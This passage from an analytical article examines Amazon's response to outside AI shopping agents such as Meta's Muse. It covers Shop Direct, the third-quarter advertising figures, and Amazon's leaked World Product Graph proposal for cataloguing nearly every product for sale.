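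Some people will also want one agent for everything. Muse can work with its user's email and Ticketmaster as well as with shops. Someone planning a walking holiday might ask it to find a free weekend, book the tickets and buy a rucksack that arrives in time. To use Amazon for the rucksack, they would have to start a separate conversation. People who stay with Muse never look at Amazon's catalogue, so it makes no difference to them.

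Shop Direct also lacks much of what brings people to Amazon. The merchant handles delivery and returns, and Prime benefits apply only at shops that use Buy with Prime. A customer who buys a candle from a small shop through Amazon therefore gets the same delivery and returns policy as one who buys it through Muse. Amazon's only advantage is the convenience of its own app, which may be enough for the many people who already have it open.

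So the expansion should work best on customers who are already on Amazon and don't find what they want. It gives people in the habit of asking an agent first very little reason to stop, but that group seems small for now.

### How many people buy through agents

Jassy addressed the question on 29 October, the day after the Shop Direct news. "Few customers are doing much shopping this way yet," he told analysts, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly", Constantin reported. He expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use to buy from Amazon. He did not mention Muse by name.

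Jassy's carefully worded sentence would be true whether hardly anyone had tried an outside agent or a great many people had each used one for an order or two. Amazon also causes part of the inconvenience, because an agent that can't get into the country's largest online shop is bound to be less convenient than going there directly. Jassy is probably right about the present, but his observation is weak evidence of what customers would do if Amazon let agents in.

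Meta, by contrast, says shopping is already the top use of Muse, according to Constantin. Both companies could be right, because Muse was less than two months old and the most common use of a new product can still be a tiny part of American shopping. "Shopping" may also include asking which rucksack is best and buying it later in the ordinary way.

The evidence that people use AI for shopping advice is much stronger. OpenAI's economists found that its bots help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. No comparable figure exists for purchases, and OpenAI removed Instant Checkout from ChatGPT in March 2026 after less than six months. For now, people seem happy to take shopping advice from AI but reluctant to buy through it.

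Some analysts see Muse as a test for Amazon. According to Constantin's account of an Axios report, Justin Post of Bank of America said so in a research note the week of the results. The block makes this a slightly strange test. If Muse users go back to Amazon to shop, Amazon will seem not to have needed agents. If they buy from other shops, Amazon will see only that some customers have ordered less.

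By the estimates for the $50 order, Amazon would bring in $7.50 if an agent placed the order in its store and $11.50 if the customer browsed and bought there directly. Refusing agents therefore brings in more money if at least about two-thirds of the refused orders are still placed on Amazon by the customers themselves. That is quite likely today, because few people use agents and most of those who do still habitually visit Amazon. It becomes less likely as more customers stop checking Amazon first.

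### Advertising after Prime Day

The results Jassy was presenting included the first weak advertising figure since the dispute over agents became prominent. Advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, to $19.64 billion, which Rijo notes was $172 million less than in the second quarter. Jassy denied that outside agents were the cause, and Amazon mainly blamed Prime Day's move from July to June.

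We can check this by adding the second and third quarters together. The total includes one Prime Day in each year, so the move doesn't affect the comparison. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the growth rates.

| Advertising revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $15.72bn | $19.81bn | 26% |
| July to September | $17.69bn | $19.64bn | 11% |
| Both quarters | $33.41bn | $39.45bn | 18% |

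Growth of 18% is far from a collapse, so Prime Day explains most of the drop. Amazon's total sales support this. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) relayed Amazon's estimate that total sales growth in the third quarter would have been about four percentage points higher if Prime Day had not moved out of the quarter. That is about $7 billion of sales, nearly all of which must belong to the stores and their advertising. Advertisers compete hardest when shoppers are most ready to buy, so the move would naturally hurt advertising more than sales.

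Prime Day explains only part of the slowdown. Amazon reported advertising growth of 22% for the last quarter of 2025, so the underlying rate had slowed by about four points. The third-quarter figure was also below forecasts, even though analysts knew by then that Prime Day had moved, but they may have misjudged how much advertising would move with it.

Jassy has an interest in denying that agents caused the slowdown, but his denial holds up well. Losing four percentage points of growth on $33.4 billion amounts to about $1.3 billion over six months. At $4 of advertising per order, agents would have had to take over more than 300 million orders to remove that much. Muse existed for only the last three weeks of the period, and Amazon was blocking it for part of that time. Comet is far too small to have taken over that many orders.

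Advice from chatbots is harder to rule out. A customer who chooses a rucksack in ChatGPT and goes to Amazon only to buy it sees fewer advertisements, even though no agent has bought anything. At 50 million shopping queries a day, OpenAI's systems would handle about nine billion in six months. If one in 27 of those replaced the browsing behind a $50 Amazon order, Amazon would lose about $1.3 billion in advertising revenue. There is no evidence of this happening at anything like that rate, and a business with $78 billion of yearly revenue tends to grow more slowly as it gets bigger. But Jassy's answer was about agents, and Amazon could lose advertising revenue to outside AI long before many people let an agent buy things for them.

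Jassy expects advertising growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter, in line with the 18% of the previous six months but below the 22% of a year earlier. Prime Day's move won't affect that quarter, so it couldn't explain a much lower figure.

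## November 2026: a plan to collect data on nearly every product

On 13 November 2026, about two weeks after Jassy told analysts that few people did much shopping through agents, Reuters described an internal Amazon document. It outlines a planned database called World Product Graph, which would cover nearly every product on sale anywhere, whether or not Amazon stocks it. According to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post carried, one reason for the plan is that customers who want to know how two products relate have to leave Amazon to look on Google, brands' websites, review sites and forums, and may then buy elsewhere. This probably happens a lot, since a 2025 Morgan Stanley report found that 57% of online shoppers start their research on Google and only 16% on Amazon.

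### A press release written in advance

This kind of document, which Amazon calls a PR/FAQ, is a press release for a product that doesn't exist yet, followed by questions and answers. Bryar and Carr, in *An insider look at Amazon's culture and processes*, describe the method from their years at the company. The person with the idea writes a press release of less than a page, as if launch day had arrived. If the product sounds no better than what people can already buy, it isn't worth building. Up to five pages of questions and answers follow, including some about how difficult and expensive the product would be to make. Colleagues read the document at a meeting and then argue over it line by line. A team may write ten drafts and meet senior leaders five times.

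The World Product Graph's date, 1 October 2027, shows when somebody at Amazon hoped to announce it, but doesn't commit anyone to it. A press release needs a date, so the writer has to propose one. The template in Intent HQ's *Write press release*, for example, opens with a city, a media outlet and "your proposed launch date". Reuters couldn't determine whether the 2027 date was realistic or whether Amazon would go ahead.

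Amazon staff wrote hundreds of PR/FAQs a year in Bryar and Carr's time, and most never became products. Based on that record alone, the World Product Graph probably wouldn't become one either.

Amazon seems to be taking the plan seriously, which improves its chances. According to the document, Coca-Cola and Bayer had already signed up to contribute product data, and Amazon had held a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" about a trial with Procter & Gamble. One of Reuters' sources said that Amazon was moving staff to get the project started. But none of the three consumer-goods companies responded to Reuters, so the evidence of their involvement comes from Amazon's own draft.

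Amazon replied that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that a brainstorming document "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans". This is a fair description of most PR/FAQs, but it is not a denial. If the document is outdated, Amazon may have since expanded, reduced or dropped the plan. Reuters' sources said that financial or other concerns might lead Amazon to change or abandon it. Articles over the next day mostly repeated Reuters' report, and nothing published by early December appears to settle whether Amazon approved the plan.

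### Listings and relations

Each of Shop Direct's 250 million entries is a listing that gives a product's name, its price and a way to buy it. In computing, a graph is a set of things joined by labelled links.

*Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph* (Dong, 2017) illustrated the idea for Amazon with two films. In its diagram, links labelled "starring" join both *Forrest Gump* and *Larry Crowne* to Tom Hanks. Software can follow these links to answer "What else has the star of *Forrest Gump* been in?" even if no web page states the answer. The diagram also has a single entry for an actress with two names, Robin Wright and Robin Wright Penn. Similarly, if forty shops sell the same candle under slightly different titles, a good product graph has one entry for the candle, with all forty offers attached.

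Amazon's *Principal Product Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from April, lists the relations that Amazon wants to record in its own catalogue, including colours and sizes, compatible accessories, bundles and packs, and successive generations of a product. Amazon already had a team working on compatibility. An earlier advertisement, *Principal Product Manager, Technical*, gives the examples of finding ink for a printer and wiper blades for a car.

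Suppose a customer owns an M20 coffee machine and asks Amazon's assistant for the cheapest water filter that fits it. (The machine and the filters are invented.) Four listings look promising:

- F2 water filter for M-series machines, $9
- F3 water filter, $14
- F3 water filters, pack of three, $36
- Clearwell water filter, $8

The F2 doesn't fit, but an assistant that relied on titles would probably choose it because it is cheap and its title mentions M-series machines. To answer correctly, the assistant needs some of the following links.

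| Link | Where Amazon might find it |
|---|---|
| The M20 takes filter F1 | The machine's manual |
| F3 has replaced F1, which is no longer on sale | The maker's support page |
| F2 fits only the M30 and later machines | The maker's support page |
| The $36 pack contains three F3 filters | A shop's listing |
| Clearwell's filter fits wherever F1 does | Clearwell's website, or a forum |

The first two links lead from the machine to the F3, at $14. The pack lowers the price to $12 a filter. The last link leads to the Clearwell filter at $8, the right choice for this customer. Each step is simple, but the facts are scattered over several websites, and collecting them is the "painstaking research" that the document proposes to spare people.

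The Clearwell link is the most useful one to the customer, and the machine's maker has the least reason to supply it. Brands will tell Amazon about their own accessories, but not that a rival's cheaper part works just as well. A graph built only from their data would steer people towards official parts. Amazon would have to get the missing links from the rivals, or from owners who had tried the parts and written about them.

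If nobody sells the Clearwell filter in Amazon's store, the graph can identify it, but the customer can't buy it there. A Shop Direct listing would let the customer buy it from Clearwell without going back to Google. The graph and Shop Direct would therefore work well together, even if different people at Amazon thought of them for different reasons.

### Where the data would come from

Under the plan, some brands and retailers would send Amazon data continuously, much as merchants already do with product feeds. Amazon would also crawl other retailers' websites. According to the document, the project "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites". For example, a maker might list the F3 filter under a menu heading for machines M10 to M25, which would show that the filter fits those machines even if its own page doesn't mention them.

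Reuters could not establish how Amazon would crawl these sites or whether it would need permission in all cases. These are important questions after what happened to small merchants with Shop Direct. Unlike Coca-Cola, which has lawyers to negotiate what it shares, a shop with one employee may never find out that Amazon has crawled its site.

The harm to such a shop would be harder to see than the harm from a bad listing. A shop might spend years working out which filters fit which coffee machines and publish the results as a guide. People find the guide, trust the shop and buy from it. If Amazon's assistant gives them the same answer, they have no need to visit. The shop would lose visitors without getting any wrong orders or complaints, and its owner couldn't tell why. Copyright would help little, because it doesn't protect bare facts such as prices or which filter fits a machine.

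The shop could use its robots.txt file to ask Amazon's crawlers to stay out, as Amazon has asked bots from Google, OpenAI and others to stay out of its own store. It would be awkward for Amazon to ignore the request.

### Errors in Amazon's assistant

According to the document, Amazon's own AI search agent often gives inaccurate information. Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026) described its answers as inaccurate or incomplete, which the new database could help correct. In public, Amazon has mostly talked about how many people use the assistant and how much they spend.

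Amazon seems to have disputed the criticism. InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reported that Amazon had told Reuters its assistant was 97% accurate. InternetUA took the figure from another Ukrainian site and does not explain what Amazon counted as an accurate answer, so the figure warrants some caution.

Amazon's figure and the document's criticism could both be right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions are easy, such as whether a rucksack comes in blue, and the assistant answers 99% of them correctly. The other five are hard, like the question about the coffee machine, and it answers only 60% of those correctly. Its overall score is still 97%. Hard questions are also the ones people take to Google. Even with a 3% error rate, if each of the assistant's 400 million yearly users asked a single question, 12 million would get a wrong answer.

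Without a graph, the AI model behind the assistant has to work out the answer from titles, descriptions, reviews and anything else it can retrieve, and it may guess if the fact it needs is missing. A graph means the database can supply the answer once the model has identified that the customer owns an M20 and wants a filter.

Better data could also let Amazon use cheaper models. Comparing a manual, a support page and four listings without mixing up the F2 and the F3 takes a fairly capable model, but a much smaller one can turn the customer's question into a database search. The smaller model would also have less to read. To use invented figures again, if the pages came to 10,000 words and the database returned 50, it would process a two-hundredth of the material. InternetUA lists high computing costs among the assistant's problems, and the number of conversations has been growing fast.

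Amazon would have to weigh these savings against the cost of the database, which includes collecting the links, checking them and updating them whenever a manufacturer changed a part. The savings would quickly cover that cost for popular printers, but for a coffee machine that three people ask about each year, it would be cheaper to have an expensive model read the manual.

A graph can also contain errors. If 97% of its links are correct and the errors are independent, an answer that depends on three links will be right only about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). A wrong link misleads everyone who asks the same question, though Amazon can correct it once for all of them. Amazon seems to expect such errors, because its April advertisement sought someone who could make "relationship defects visible" and reduce them across the whole catalogue.

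### What the graph would do about outside agents

The document's purpose goes beyond improving Amazon's assistant. Despite what Jassy told analysts, Amazon's executives were increasingly wary of outside agents, according to people familiar with the matter cited in 东方财富网's *亚马逊被曝酝酿“世界商品图谱”计划 拟收录全球几乎所有在售商品数据* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. The executives feared that agents would send people to other websites with fuller product information.

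They had some reason to worry. According to the same article, Muse had attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada since September, and JPMorgan analysts thought it could become the most-used consumer AI app after ChatGPT. In October, news came that Amazon had also blocked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk responded on X that perhaps they should start a competitor to Amazon.

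The same people expected that once Amazon had the world's largest product database, outside agents would have to search it instead of other retailers' sites, which would help protect Amazon's advertising. But Amazon keeps these agents out, so they couldn't search the database unless Amazon changed its policy. Even if an agent did get in, it would still ignore the ads.

Amazon could solve both problems by selling approved agents access to the graph, either for a fee or on condition that they complete purchases in its store. That would fit Jassy's remark about working with general-purpose agents. But the agents' developers might decline. Much of the graph would come from public websites, which their agents can read directly, so they wouldn't have to use Amazon's version. They would pay only if it saved them enough work or included something they couldn't get elsewhere, such as the data that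 brands had agreed to send.

The plan makes more sense as a way to keep customers from leaving. A customer who gets a correct answer about the filter from Amazon's assistant has one less reason to try Muse.

### Is Shop Direct part of a larger design?

Amazon wanted to know about every product long before Shop Direct. The abstract of *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*, from a research workshop, describes a project at Amazon to build "an authoritative knowledge graph for all products in the world". Dong's slides for a June 2017 talk of the same title gave the project's mission as "to answer any question about products and related knowledge in the world". The leaked Project Starfish documents contained a similar goal, and in March 2026 Doerr wanted her shopping agent to know about all the inventory in existence. Outside agents therefore can't have given Amazon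 the idea, though they may have made it more urgent. The history also gives reason to doubt the plan, since Amazon staff were still writing proposals for much the same thing nine years after Dong's talk.

The two projects appear to have begun in different parts of the company. Reuters reported that Robert Tekiela, a vice president, was organising the World Product Graph in Selection & Catalog Systems. Amazon's *Principal Product Manager* (2025), a job advertisement from May of that year, was for someone in Amazon Search, which also ran Rufus, to lead the listing of products from other websites. A year later, according to an advertisement on the jobs site abilityLinks, Amazon was looking for a product manager to serve as a "strategic bridge" between the catalogue team and its AI shopping services, which suggests that the projects did not start as a single plan.

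The timing doesn't suggest a single plan either. A year before the graph's proposed launch, Shop Direct had already reached 250 million products, and it would help Amazon even without the graph. Its data would still be useful for the graph, though. Merchants who join Shop Direct give Amazon a broad licence to use their catalogue data, and nothing in Thompson's summary of the terms would obviously stop Amazon from using it to record which products belong together.

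The document is therefore good evidence that Shop Direct serves an aim Amazon has had for years, but weak evidence that Amazon planned the October expansion as a step towards the World Product Graph. The second claim would be much more convincing with proof that Shop Direct's feeds already supply data to the graph.
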